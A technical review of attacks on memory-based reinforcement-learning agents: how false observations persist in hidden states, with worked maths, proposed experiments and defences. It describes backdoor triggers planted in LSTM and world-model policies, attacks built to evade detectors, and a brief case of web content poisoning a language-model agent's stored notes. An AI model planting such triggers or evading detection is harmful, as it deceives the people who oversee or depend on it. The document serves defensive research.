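A short literature search found no work from 2025 or 2026 in which an observation adversary receives a recurrent victim's hidden state, though attackers in this literature often have a lot of other information. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the attacker has the victim's policy, all its defences and the true state at every step. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes one version in which the attacker has full access to the policy and another in which it builds a substitute by observing the victim's behaviour. An attacker with full access could compute a recurrent victim's hidden state, but would also have to learn how to steer that state.

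Some theory restricts the adversary in a similar way. *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (2024) lets the victim use its whole history, while the attacker chooses each false observation from only the current true state and the step number. Such an attacker could still defeat the drone by showing left on odd steps and right on even ones. But when the environment or the victim's actions are random, the victim can reach the same state at the same step through different histories, and so with different hidden states. This attacker must treat all these cases the same way, so a guarantee against it may fail against an attacker that can distinguish them.

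### A test that would separate the explanations

The most direct test would attack each trained agent with two learned adversaries that differ only in their input. The first would see the true state and have its own LSTM, as in the ATLA experiments. The second would also see the victim's hidden and cell states. If the LSTM agents keep their lead against the second adversary, memory probably makes them more robust. If they lose it, the earlier attacks were too weak to expose them. Training both adversaries for longer would show whether the agents' reward is still falling, in which case neither result is final.

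The agents would need the same number of parameters and the same number of training steps. Resetting an LSTM's hidden state at every step would remove its memory while keeping the parameter count the same. In the ATLA experiments, agents trained against an adversary had 5 million steps on three of the robots, and feedforward agents trained without one had 2 million. Zhang and colleagues say that longer training did not help agents under strong attacks, but equal training would rule out training length as an explanation.

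The test should also cover all eight combinations of memory, adversarial training and smoothness training. This would show whether memory still improves robustness once the network is no longer overly sensitive to small changes in its input. Each combination needs many trained agents, all attacked at full strength, with the full range of results reported instead of one agent's average.

Such a test would require training 33,600 adversaries per robot, assuming 21 agents per combination and 100 adversaries of each of two kinds for every agent. Zhang and colleagues trained 700 to 1,400. Using 10 agents per combination and 20 well-chosen settings for each kind of adversary would reduce the number to 3,200.

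A much simpler check could come first. The gridworld controller from 2021 is small enough to solve the equation for Ṽ(s, h) exactly by computer. An ordinary learned adversary could then be trained against the same controller without seeing its memory state, and comparing its damage with the exact solution would directly measure how much such an adversary misses.

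## How one false observation can affect many later decisions

The damage from an attack can outlast the attack. Suppose one false reading places the self-driving car too far left, so it steers right and ends up on ice or against a wall. The loss continues even if every later reading is true, because the attack has changed the car's physical situation. Any agent can suffer this kind of damage, with or without memory.

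A car with memory can also drive badly while it is still safely in its lane. The false reading remains in its hidden state, so the car may keep steering right for several steps even though every new reading is true. This cannot happen to a memoryless agent, which has no hidden state.

The two routes feed each other. If a small attack changes the true state by δs and the hidden state by δh, and all later observations are true, the changes develop approximately like this:

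δs(t+1) = C · δs(t) + D · δh(t)

δh(t+1) = J · δh(t) + G · δs(t+1)

C describes how a displacement in the environment carries forward, and D describes how far a change in the hidden state moves the environment through the agent's action. J describes how much of an earlier change in the hidden state survives the next memory update, and G describes how strongly a new observation affects the hidden state. J is zero in a memoryless agent. In an agent with memory, a wrong hidden state moves the car, and the car's new position then enters the hidden state as a true observation. A fall in reward after an attack therefore doesn't show whether the error persisted through memory or through the car's position.

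### Damage through the world

This route can do a lot of harm on its own. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) attacked OpenVLA-OFT, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a simulated robot arm. They covered 5% of the picture in both camera views with a patch whose pixels were chosen to disrupt the arm's movements. They later removed the patch and let the same network finish the task with clean images.

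The network appears to have no memory. Wu and colleagues restarted episodes by restoring the simulator, the gripper's controller and the current observation, but no internal state from the network, and the replayed actions matched the originals exactly. The controller, however, stores a command, and when they did not restore it, the first action after a restart could change by 0.148 in normalized units.

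The table shows the share of episodes, across ten long tasks, in which the arm still completed its task after the attack stopped. The network plans eight movements at a time, which together take 0.4 seconds, so even one false image affects eight movements.

| Time since the patch first clearly changed the actions | Adversarial patch | Patch with random pixels | Equally large errors, random directions | Equally large errors, one direction |
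|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 77.9% | 94.8% | 97.4% | 92.2% |
| 0.4 s | 70.7% | 93.3% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| 0.8 s | 64.9% | 94.6% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
| 2 s | 36.2% | 95.7% | 89.9% | 87.0% |

Without any patch, the arm completed the task in all of these episodes. The last two columns are controls in which Wu and colleagues added errors directly to the arm's movements, as large as those the adversarial patch caused. These added errors did far less lasting harm, even when they all pointed the same way. The adversarial patch must therefore have moved the arm into positions that are unusually hard to recover from, though the experiments don't identify what makes them hard.

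In this case "lasting" means that the arm ran out of time. No object left the workspace, and every failed episode used all its allowed steps, so some might have succeeded with a longer limit. In other environments a failure can be permanent. For example, a car that has hit a wall can't get back on the road, even if all its later observations are correct.

Wu and colleagues also retrained the network on states that the attack had caused. They switched to the retrained version while the patch was still visible, and switching earlier worked better. The arm completed 47.4% of the long tasks when they switched after 0.4 seconds, 20.5% when they switched after two seconds, and 7.7% with no switch. The retrained network resists the patch better, but it has to start from wherever the old one left the arm.

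### How an error travels through the hidden state

To look at the hidden state alone, suppose that the false observation does not change the true state and that every later observation is the same as it would have been without the attack. A false observation that differs from the true one by δo at step t then changes the hidden state k steps later by about

δh(t+k) ≈ J(t+k) · … · J(t+2) · J(t+1) · G(t) · δo

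Each J is a Jacobian, a matrix that shows how much each number in the new hidden state changes when a number in the old one changes slightly. The formula comes from applying the chain rule once per step. Multiplying the result by how strongly the agent's action depends on the hidden state at that moment gives the change in the action. That dependence can be zero for a long time. For example, a false belief about which exit to take has no effect until the car reaches the junction.

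If the hidden state is a single number, so is J. With J = 0.9 at every step, an error halves about every seven steps. With J = 1.1, it doubles about every seven steps, so an error of 0.001 exceeds 0.1 after 49 steps. The error cannot grow forever, because the outputs of an LSTM stay between −1 and 1. The formula stops being accurate long before the outputs reach those limits.

When a hidden state has several numbers, an error in it can grow before it fades. Suppose the state has two numbers, and at each step the first becomes half its old value plus ten times the second, while the second halves. An error of 1 in the second number produces errors of 10, 10, 7.5 and 5 in the first over the next four steps. The agent can make its worst mistakes before the error fades. The error is guaranteed to shrink from the start only if every J shrinks every possible error by at least a fixed factor. This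 condition also bounds the accumulated error.

An LSTM that has learned to remember something for 50 steps can usually also be misled about it for 50 steps. It learns by backpropagation through time, which works out how an old observation affected a later reward by multiplying the same Jacobians that determine how a small error carries forward. If their product over 50 steps is close to zero, the network gets almost no signal that would teach it to use an observation from that long ago. If the product is not close to zero, a false observation at that step can affect the network for just as long.

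### Errors that never fade

A hidden state can also latch, which means that one observation switches it from one stable value to another, where it stays. Take a memory that holds a single number and follows

m(t) = tanh( 2 m(t−1) + o(t) )

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. If the observations are 0, this memory settles at either +0.96 or −0.96, so it can store one bit, such as whether to turn left or right at the next junction.

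Suppose the memory holds +0.96 and receives a false observation of −1. It drops to 0.72, climbs to 0.90 and 0.95, and soon returns to +0.96. A false observation of −3 instead sends it to −0.80, then −0.92, and finally −0.96. The memory switches sign this way when the false observation is below about −1.9, and it then stays negative until a strongly positive observation switches it back.

The Jacobian formula does not predict this latching. At +0.96 the Jacobian is about 0.17, so the formula predicts that a false observation of −3 leaves the memory 0.25 too low at first, 0.04 too low one step later, and less than 0.01 too low the step after that. The formula works well for small errors, but we would have wrongly concluded from it that this memory was safe. Neither a small Jacobian along an unattacked run nor a test with small perturbations rules out latching.

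In an LSTM, the forget gate largely determines how long an error lasts. Each number in the cell state follows

c(t) = forget(t) × c(t−1) + input(t) × new(t)

where forget(t) and input(t) are the gate values and new(t) is the content that the network proposes to add. If the gates stay the same, an error in c shrinks by the factor forget(t) at every step.

| Forget gate | Error left after 10 steps | Error left after 100 steps |
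|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | practically none |
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% |

A stored error can also change later gate values through the LSTM's previous output, which gives the error more ways to spread and makes latching possible.

A false observation can also do lasting damage by erasing something true. If it lowers the forget gate to 0.1 for a single step, 90% of the stored number is lost. Later observations can replace the lost information only if they contain it. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical robot approaching an obstacle hidden from its view. If the robot's internal state loses the obstacle's location, its planner may choose a path straight through the obstacle, even if every observation since the loss has been true.

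### A running average

A running average is one of the simplest memories, and it shows why the same memory can help against one attack and do harm under another. The figures in this part are new arithmetic. At every step, the agent moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards the new observation:

m(t) = 0.9 m(t−1) + 0.1 o(t)

If the true reading is always 0 and the adversary shows a single reading of 1, a memoryless agent has an error of 1 for one step. The averaging agent has errors of 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on, each 10% smaller than the last.

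Whether averaging is better depends on how large an error the agent can tolerate. If its actions go wrong when the error exceeds 0.2, the memoryless agent makes one mistake and the averaging agent makes none. If they go wrong when the error exceeds 0.05, the memoryless agent still makes one mistake, but the averaging agent makes seven.

The averaging agent's errors add up to 1, the same as the memoryless agent's, because averaging spreads an error over time without reducing its total. If harm is proportional to the error, the two agents suffer equally. If harm grows with the square of the error, as it often does when a machine has to hold a position, the averaging agent suffers about a twentieth as much harm as the memoryless agent.

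Longer attacks favour the memoryless agent. The table counts the steps with a wrong action, including those after the attack has stopped.

| False readings in a row | Memoryless agent | Averaging agent, errors up to 0.2 tolerated | Averaging agent, errors up to 0.05 tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 19 |
| 4 | 4 | 7 | 22 |
| 10 | 10 | 19 | 34 |

If the adversary adds the same offset at every step, the average converges to the full offset, reaching 90% of it after 22 steps and 99% after 44. When the attack stops, the memoryless agent acts correctly at once, while the averaging agent keeps making mistakes for another 15 steps if it tolerates errors up to 0.2, or 28 steps if it tolerates errors up to 0.05.

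This average does better against independent random noise, reducing the typical error by 77%. Trained agents benefit from memory in a similar way. In *Memory-based Deep Reinforcement Learning for POMDP*, Meng, Gorbet and Kulić (2021) trained agents to control simulated robots whose sensors either added random noise or blanked the whole observation 20% of the time. An agent with memory (an LSTM) did better than the memoryless agents under both faults. When observations were blanked, the memoryless agents mostly failed, while the LSTM agent came close to its normal score.

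The LSTM in that study processes only a fixed window of recent steps, for example the last five. Like the four-frame input of the Atari agents, this window limits how long a false reading stays in the agent's input, but the agent also loses any older true information. At a random blanking rate of 20%, six observations in a row are blanked about once in 16,000 steps, whereas an adversary allowed to blank observations can cause this at any time.

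### Triggers planted during training

The clearest demonstration that one observation can redirect a recurrent policy for the rest of an episode comes from agents deliberately trained with a backdoor. In *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models*, Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019) trained a two-layer LSTM policy to cross a grid without falling into holes. The agent saw only the cells next to it. It was meant to go to the top right corner, but if a coloured patch appeared in its view for a single step, it was meant to go to the top left instead.

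The agent learned both behaviours by training in two environments. In the normal one, it always earned its reward at the proper destination. In the other, the patch appeared at a random step, and from then on the agent earned a reward only at the attacker's destination. So the agent had to remember whether it had seen the patch.

Without the patch, the tampered agent was hard to tell from a clean one. On the kind of grid used in training (17 × 17 cells with 30 holes), the two agents' success rates were 93.4% and 94.8%. When the patch appeared, the tampered agent went to the attacker's destination in 99.4% of runs on a 19 × 19 grid with 19 holes. On a 7 × 7 grid with 7 holes, it did so in only 54.9% of runs, perhaps because the trips were too short for the cell state to settle.

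Yang and colleagues then recorded the hidden and cell states over 350 runs with the patch and 350 without it. In both the clean and tampered agents, some numbers did not change, and others jumped but soon returned to normal. Some numbers moved to a new level and stayed there only in the tampered agent. When Yang and colleagues changed these numbers by hand, the agent switched destination but still avoided the holes. This is good evidence that these few numbers stored the goal, since a correlation alone would not show that they controlled it.

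Ordinary observations could also switch the agent to the attacker's goal. In an empty 23 × 23 grid, the tampered agent went to the attacker's destination although no patch had appeared, and the numbers that stored its goal shifted at around step 24. In 27 × 27 grids with 27 holes and no patch, it reached the proper destination in 79.5% of runs, compared with 99.8% for the clean agent. Yang and colleagues suspect that the input or forget gates reacted abnormally to sequences unlike those in training. An observation adversary could search for such sequences.

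More recent work suggests that a recurrent network does not keep following a trigger unless training rewards it for doing so. In *TrojanWorld*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tampered with agents that learn a model of their environment and use its predictions to choose actions. The trigger was a magenta sphere that appeared for about 16% of an episode, and the planted behaviour was a fixed target action. The table gives the average distance from that action on two simulated control tasks, where 0 means the agent performs it exactly.

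| Agent | Untampered, after the sphere | Tampered, sphere visible | Tampered, after the sphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 (recurrent) | 0.961 | 0.030 | 0.138 |
| R2-Dreamer (recurrent) | 0.945 | 0.026 | 0.033 |
| TD-MPC2 (plans by search) | 0.880 | 0.217 | 0.866 |

The two recurrent agents kept performing the target action after the sphere disappeared, while TD-MPC2 returned almost to normal. Huang, Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to TD-MPC2's limited memory of the trigger. But they also trained the recurrent agents to continue the planted behaviour for eight steps after the sphere disappeared, but TD-MPC2 for only two. Each result comes from ten episodes per task.

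The training had a separate component for persistence, which was removed in a test with DreamerV3 on one of the tasks. While the sphere was visible, the agent followed the target action as closely as before, at a distance of 0.018. After the sphere disappeared, the distance rose to 0.799, compared with 0.008 when the component was present. Both versions had moved almost identically up to that point, so they had probably reached similar true states. The robot's unusual position was therefore not enough to keep the behaviour going.

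This still doesn't prove that the hidden state kept the behaviour going. Training for persistence may have taught the agent to take the target action in that unusual position, which would keep it there. The agent would then continue the behaviour because of its position, even if it forgot the sphere immediately.

The reaction was also easier to remove after the sphere had gone than while it was in view. Huang, Liang and colleagues pruned 5% of the DreamerV3 model's features and retrained it on clean data. The distance after the sphere had gone then rose from 0.008 to 0.395, but with the sphere in view it was still only 0.025.

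Someone who tampers with training can create a latch and choose what switches it, while an adversary who controls only the observations has to find one that ordinary training happened to produce. In the grid task, an honest agent always has the same destination, so it has no reason to store it in a form that one observation could change. If a sign at the start of each episode showed which corner to go to, training would reward the agent for remembering the sign until the end, and a false sign could then mislead it for the whole episode. Honest policies are probably most exposed on tasks where they must remember something they see only once.

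### Delayed effects in honestly trained policies

There is much less evidence about policies that nobody has tampered with, and a brief search found few measurements. In the POPGym Arcade experiments, a noisy observation could still change a choice 100 steps later, but a changed choice does not necessarily reduce reward by much. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the clean agent's hidden state returned to normal after the patch and the agent reached its proper destination, but nobody had designed the patch to mislead that agent.

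In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring this effect under attack. They tested four recurrent agents of the Dreamer family, trained without tampering, against five attacks that alter the camera image. The attacker could read the agent's hidden state, which most attackers in this literature cannot. On four simulated control tasks, they compared attacks on every frame with attacks on only some frames. The table gives the score as a share of the maximum for two of the agents, averaged over several attack strengths. The averages over the five attacks were calculated for this report.

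| Frames attacked | Share of frames | R2-Dreamer | Dreamer-InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.515 | 0.440 |
| First half of the episode | 50% | 0.712 | 0.637 |
| Second half of the episode | 50% | 0.782 | 0.765 |
| Every second frame | 50% | 0.740 | 0.694 |
| Every fourth frame | 25% | 0.934 | 0.900 |
| Every sixth frame | 17% | 0.953 | 0.928 |

Attacks on the first half of an episode did more damage than attacks on the second half, although they falsified the same number of frames. Zhang, Tan and colleagues conclude that early errors stay in the hidden state and mislead the agent after the attack has stopped. That may be right, but a memoryless agent could show the same pattern. A robot that falls over early has to get up before it can collect any reward, and one that is late reaching its target loses reward for the rest of the episode. A memoryless agent attacked on the same schedule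 would have been a useful control. It would also help to know how much reward each agent earned in the second half after a first-half attack.

Wang and colleagues raise the same doubt about these experiments in their survey. One of the five attacks pushes the hidden state as far as possible from its unattacked value. A fall in reward under this attack still doesn't show that the corrupted hidden state caused it, because the same false image also affects the current action. R2-Dreamer scored 0.720 when its hidden state was attacked during the first half, slightly higher than the 0.692 it scored under an attack aimed at its actions.

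The attacks on scattered frames suggest that these agents recover quickly from isolated errors. Random noise on every sixth frame left R2-Dreamer with a score of 0.962, which is probably close to its score without an attack. Relative to that baseline, falsifying every second frame caused about half the loss of a full attack, but falsifying every fourth frame caused only 6% of that loss. For Dreamer-InfoNCE, the corresponding figures are 51% and 11%. If each false frame did the same damage regardless of the others, falsifying a quarter of the frames would cause a quarter of the loss.

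A running average can produce this pattern. The average described above peaks at 0.53 when every second reading is a false 1, and at 0.29 when every fourth reading is. An agent that tolerates errors up to 0.4 would fail in the first case and make no mistakes in the second. But a heavy robot also smooths out brief errors, because one wrong push hardly changes its speed. The recovery may therefore be due as much to the robot's body as to the agent's memory.

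Results from these attacks may also understate how long an error can last. At each attacked frame, the attacker chose the change that did the most harm at that step, by some measure such as the distance between the attacked and unattacked hidden states. It did not search for changes whose effects would appear later. A large shift in the hidden state may fade within a few steps, while a smaller shift in the right direction may switch a latch and last longer.

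A simple experiment would separate the two routes. At step t, one computes the agent's action and new hidden state twice, once from the true observation and once from the false one. The episode then continues in four versions, all with true observations from the next step on:

| Action carried out at step t | Hidden state kept after step t | What the loss measures |
|---|---|---|
| From the true observation | From the true observation | no attack |
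| From the false observation | From the true observation | damage through the world |
| From the true observation | From the false observation | damage through the hidden state |
| From the false observation | From the false observation | both together |

If the losses in the middle two rows do not add up to the loss in the last row, the routes interact. Wu and colleagues have shown how to restart a simulated robot exactly, which is the hardest part. A recurrent policy would also require saving and restoring its hidden state.

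### Agents that keep written notes

Agents built on language models often have a different kind of memory, notes that they write and read again in later tasks. A false statement from a web page or a document can enter these notes and mislead the agent long after the page has gone. The note doesn't fade through a forget gate, and it may have no effect until a related task leads the agent to look it up. If the agent then writes new notes based on the false one, deleting the original no longer solves the problem. However, a person can read a note, check where it came from and delete it, which is much harder with the numbers in a hidden state. Wang and colleagues don't count such stored records as memory in their discussion of attacks, and the formulas for hidden states don't describe them either. But with both kinds of memory, the agent can act on a false observation that it is no longer receiving.

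## When past observations can correct a false one

An agent can use memory to correct a false observation if the memory holds enough true ones to outweigh it. The following example, which is not from the literature, shows how many are enough. An agent passes a sign showing whether to turn left or right at a later junction. Both directions are equally likely to be correct, and the adversary reverses the sign in a fraction q of episodes.

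An agent that follows the remembered sign turns the right way in a fraction 1 − q of episodes, while an agent that tosses a coin does so in half of them. Trusting memory therefore helps only when q is below 1/2. If the agent knew that q was higher, it could do the opposite of what the sign indicated, but an adversary that knew this rule would leave the sign alone. If nothing limits q, no rule is guaranteed to do better than a coin toss, so the agent may as well forget the sign.

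Now suppose the agent passes five copies of the sign and the adversary can reverse at most two. An agent that follows the majority always turns the correct way, while a single reversal can fool an agent that remembers only the last copy.

| Copies reversed | Follows the majority | Follows the last copy | Do the copies disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | right | right | no |
| 1 or 2 | right | wrong if the last copy is false | yes |
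| 3 or 4 | wrong | wrong if the last copy is false | yes |
| 5 | wrong | wrong | no |

With three or four reversals, the agent can tell that something is wrong but cannot correct it by voting. With five, its memory contains nothing suspicious.

Repeating an observation helps against an adversary only if the number of copies it can reverse doesn't grow with the number of repetitions. An adversary that reverses all five copies in a share q of episodes brings the success rate back to 1 − q. If each copy instead has an independent 40% chance of being false, the majority is right in 68% of episodes with five copies and 85% with 25.

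Instead of storing every copy, the agent can keep a running total, adding 1 for left and subtracting 1 for right, as long as the total fades slowly. If the total loses half its value between copies, the last copy outweighs the other four together. To withstand any two reversals, the total has to keep at least about 85% of its value between copies. If the copies are ten steps apart, an LSTM that stores the total in its cell state needs a forget gate of about 0.984 or higher. That setting also makes a stored error last for a long time.

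### Recovering a state when some sensors are false

Control engineers have proved a more general version of the majority rule. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, consider a machine whose state x consists of n numbers and whose p sensors give the readings y:

x(t+1) = A x(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + e(t)

The matrix A describes how the state changes, C describes what each sensor measures, and e(t) contains the attacker's false additions. The result depends on these conditions:

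- The agent knows A and C exactly, and neither the movement nor the true readings contain noise. The agent may also steer the machine, as long as it knows its own commands.
- The attacker controls at most k sensors. The agent doesn't know which ones, but they stay the same throughout.
- The attacked sensors may report any values at all, however large.

The agent can then recover the state exactly from T steps of readings if and only if every pair of different starting states gives different true readings on more than 2k sensors. A sensor counts if its readings differ in at least one of the T steps.

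To see why 2k is the limit, suppose two starting states differ on only 2k sensors. If the machine starts in the first state, the attacker can make k of those sensors read as they would in the second. If it starts in the second, the attacker can make the other k read as they would in the first, so the agent receives the same readings in both cases.

Therefore, k must be less than half of p. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all choices of A and C reach this limit within n steps, and that remembering more than n steps never raises the number of attacks the agent can tolerate.

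In one of their examples, five boxes sit on a turntable with five scales around it, and each box moves to the next scale at every step. After one step, each box has been weighed once, so nothing contradicts a false weight. A memoryless agent only ever has one weight per box, so it cannot tolerate any false scales. An agent with memory has three weights for each box after three steps, each from a different scale, so it can tolerate one false scale. After five steps it can tolerate two, just as it could with two reversed copies of the sign.

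This correction depends on the attacker controlling the same scales throughout. An attacker that controls only one scale at a time, but can switch at every step, could follow one box around the turntable and falsify three of its five weight readings. Fawzi and colleagues consider a fixed set of attacked sensors realistic when taking over a sensor takes much longer than estimating the state.

In an SA-MDP, the adversary can change every number in the observation, as long as the result stays within B(s). Majority voting therefore gives no guarantee, since all the readings may be wrong in the same direction. Each reading is still within ε of the true value.

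Some systems that people build also fall outside "almost all" systems. Fawzi and colleagues simulated a power network with 35 sensors, where the state could be recovered with at most 17 of them attacked. Finding the smallest set of false sensors that explains the readings is NP-hard in general, so they used a faster method that minimizes the total size of the discrepancies. It recovered the state in every run with up to 4 attacked sensors, and in more than 90% of runs with up to 12.

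But they picked the attacked sensors at random and never attacked the one that measures a generator's rotor angle. The other 34 sensors cannot determine the state without it, so an attacker free to choose its targets would need to attack only that sensor.

Noise complicates matters further, because a small false value can pass for an ordinary error. *Secure State Estimation* (2015) addresses that case.

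### Keeping every state that still fits

An agent can use its history without deciding which observations are false. Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, keep a set M of all the true states that remain possible:

1. At the start, M contains every state within ε of the first observation.
2. After each action, the agent replaces M with all the states that the action could have led to from the states in M.
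3. When the next observation arrives, the agent removes every state that is more than ε away from it.
4. The agent considers the worst state in M for each action, and takes the action whose worst case is best.

The last step chooses

a = argmax over a of min over m in M of Q(m, a)

where Q(m, a) is the estimated value of taking action a in state m. Steps 1 to 3 are how the car narrowed down its position in the earlier example. Unlike the belief update for a POMDP, they need no assumption about which false observation the adversary prefers.

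If the agent knows the dynamics and ε, a false observation can never remove the true state from M, because that state is always reachable and within ε of what the agent sees. The adversary can at most make an observation uninformative. If the agent underestimates ε, however, one observation can remove the true state, and every later M then starts from the wrong states.

Computing M exactly is infeasible when states consist of many continuous numbers. Sun and Zheng therefore use a recurrent network that maintains 30 weighted guesses, called particles, and turns each into a predicted true state. They trained it on 30 episodes in which both the agent and the attacker acted at random. Nothing guarantees that the true state is close to any of the 30 predictions, so the approximation lacks the exact method's main advantage.

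They tested this agent, BP-DQN, on a 10 × 10 map with walls, where it earned 200 for reaching gold and lost 50 for reaching a bomb and 1 per step. The agent observed its coordinates and moved 0.5 units at a time. The table gives the lowest average score under three attacks. SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN are memoryless agents with robust training.

| Agent | No attack | Attacked, ε = 0.1 | Attacked, ε = 0.5 |
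|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 156.5 | −10.7 | −53 |
| SA-DQN | 20.8 | −97.5 | −100 |
| WocaR-DQN | −63 | −100 | −63.2 |
| BP-DQN | 163 | 147 | 114 |

The two robust baselines did badly even without an attack, so beating them is weak evidence that BP-DQN resists attacks. The comparison with ordinary DQN is more useful, although each score is an average of only ten episodes. At ε = 0.5, BP-DQN's lowest score of 114 has a standard error of about 36.

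Another test comes close to isolating the effect of memory. BP-DQN scored 176 under one of the attacks at ε = 0.5, but −71 when Sun and Zheng replaced its predicted states with random states from around the current observation. Some of this drop may come from the sudden change, since the agent had trained with the narrower predictions. An ordinary DQN that acted on a single predicted state scored 45.7, which suggests that history helped by itself but helped more when the agent also prepared for the worst case.

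None of the three attacks targeted the set of predictions. BP-DQN scored higher under two of them at ε = 0.5 than it did without an attack, so those two probably did it little harm. Sun and Zheng describe attacking the agent's belief as an open problem. Until someone tests such an attack, these scores are only upper estimates, like those of the LSTM policies.

The method is slower than SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN, but not prohibitively so. Training took about 9 hours, compared with 3 and 3.5, and the trained agent processed 192 frames per second, compared with 607 and 721.

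It also needs a clean environment to train in. When the prediction network had only 30 clean episodes and the rest of training used attacked observations, the score without an attack fell from 163 to 102, and the lowest score at ε = 0.5 fell from 114 to 13. Sun and Zheng describe the loss from noisy training as small, which is roughly true of their results on the Atari game Freeway but not of these.

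The defence for Atari games did not use past observations. Instead, a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, cleaned each observation before the agent acted. In Pong, with changes of up to 15 grey levels per pixel, the agent's lowest score was 19.3 out of 21, while SA-DQN scored −21. This fits the argument by Li and colleagues that small pixel changes make the agent's network err without removing the information needed to choose the right action. Cleaning slowed the agent to 6.6 frames per second, or 93 with a faster diffusion model whose lowest score was 18.2.

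### Using past rewards to choose a policy

The agent in *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* uses memory to choose among five trained policies, without trying to work out which observations were false. It follows one policy for a whole episode and records how much reward it earned. Over many episodes, it comes to favour the policy that does best against the current attacker.

At the start of each episode, the agent draws a policy with a probability proportional to

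exp( η × total estimated reward of that policy so far )

where η controls how quickly it changes its preferences. The estimate for the chosen policy is its reward divided by the probability of choosing it, and the other policies get zero for that episode. Dividing in this way compensates for policies that the agent rarely tries.

If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1 and an episode has H steps, the agent's average shortfall per episode, compared with always using the best of its K policies, is at most

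2H √( K ln K / T )

after T episodes. With five policies and 800 episodes, this comes to 20% of the maximum reward. Getting the bound down to 1% would take about 320,000 episodes. In the experiments the agent learned much faster than the bound requires, and found the best policy within 800 episodes.

The table shows the lowest average reward under four attacks, with the same perturbation limits as the ATLA experiments. PA-ATLA trains against PA-AD, an attack by Sun and colleagues (2021) that begins by learning which way to push the agent's action.

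| Agent | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLA-PPO | 1,232 | 1,224 | 220 | 2,576 |
| PA-ATLA-PPO | 1,529 | 2,248 | 2,986 | 3,840 |
| WocaR-PPO | 2,390 | 2,722 | 3,164 | 4,269 |
| Choice among five policies | 2,526 | 5,803 | 4,312 | 4,411 |

The adaptive agent clearly leads on Walker2d and Ant, but its lead on Hopper and HalfCheetah is less than one and a half standard errors. It also scored far higher than the others on Walker2d without an attack (6,319, against at most 4,178), so part of its lead there may come from better policies rather than from choosing among them. The adaptive agent took about twice as long to train as the rival methods.

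The ATLA row also offers evidence on whether recurrent policies are robust or only harder to attack. Its agents are probably the best ones that Zhang and colleagues reported in 2021, which had an LSTM and smoothness training, because the scores under the older attacks match. PA-AD lowered these agents' worst-case reward on all four robots, by 94% on Ant, so the older attacks had done much less damage than was possible.

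A small set of policies cannot cover every possible attacker. *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* proves this with an example in which two states call for opposite actions. At each step the attacker either shows the true state or swaps the two, so the agent should either trust the observation or take the opposite action. Over 20 steps the attacker can follow 2^20 (about a million) different sequences, and any set with fewer policies than that must fall short against at least one of them. The guaranteed shortfall is only a quarter of one step's reward, though, or slightly more than 1% of the total over 20 steps. In the robot tasks, three policies were enough to beat the rival agents.

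### Corrections that come too late

All these methods take time, and the agent has to act in the meantime. The turntable needs five steps to expose two false scales. Choosing among policies can take hundreds of episodes, which is acceptable in a simulator but not for a car that may crash in the first episode.

Whether an agent can recover also depends on where it is attacked. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a narrow bridge. On open ground, where nearby positions lead to similar futures, the agent can recover even if an adversary hides almost all information. If the adversary hides everything while the agent is on the bridge, crossing becomes virtually impossible, even after unlimited training. A robust agent should take another route if there is one. If there isn't, the task is solvable only if the attack is weak.

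Memory can keep the car on course for a while during such a crossing. Suppose the car knows its sideways position to within 10 cm when it reaches the bridge, and each step without a usable reading adds 2 cm of uncertainty. It can then drive 20 steps before the uncertainty reaches 50 cm. Whether the car gets across depends on the length of the bridge and the accuracy of the last good readings.

### False observations that fit the past

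An agent that checks for contradictions can miss a false history that contains none. If the adversary reverses all five copies of the sign, the copies still agree with one another. Left and right were equally likely to begin with, so the reversal doesn't change how often each sign appears in the long run either.

*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) studies adversaries that keep the whole series of observations statistically close to what the agent would see without an attack. In the extreme case the two have the same distribution, so no test of the agent's observations and actions can detect the attack better than guessing, however much the agent remembers.

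An adversary that stays hidden can usually do less damage. In one of their examples, an episode starts in one of two states, with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, and the agent must choose the action that suits the state. Without an attack, it earns 1 on average. An adversary that always swaps the two states reduces this to 0, but the rarer state then appears twice as often as the other, which the agent can notice over many episodes. An adversary that preserves the frequencies can swap the more common state only half the time, and the agent still earns 1/6 on average. A detector can therefore protect some reward without ever raising an alarm, because the adversary must limit its attack to avoid detection.

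The experiments covered four simulated control tasks. A detector trained on clean episodes caught the older attacks almost every time but rarely caught the illusory ones. The older attacks did more damage when no detector was used, but the illusory attacks did the most damage when Franzmeyer and colleagues counted detected attacks as harmless.

Ten people who watched videos of two of the tasks also spotted the older attacks easily, but the rates at which they called illusory attacks and clean episodes suspicious did not differ significantly. With so few participants, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

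A Kalman filter has a related weakness, which control engineers study as false data injection. Every reading it accepts moves its estimate. A series of slightly false readings can pass every check while the estimate drifts from the truth, because the filter checks each reading against a memory that earlier false readings have already shifted.

Tracking the set of possible states handles such attacks better. Suppose the adversary adds 0.3 m to every position reading. The readings agree with one another and with the car's movements, so a detector that looks for contradictions finds none. An agent that therefore trusted the readings would steer by a position that was 0.3 m off. If the agent instead tracks every position consistent with errors of up to ε = 0.5 m, the true position stays in the set. Past readings don't narrow the set, but the agent still knows how uncertain it is.

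### Evidence the adversary cannot reach

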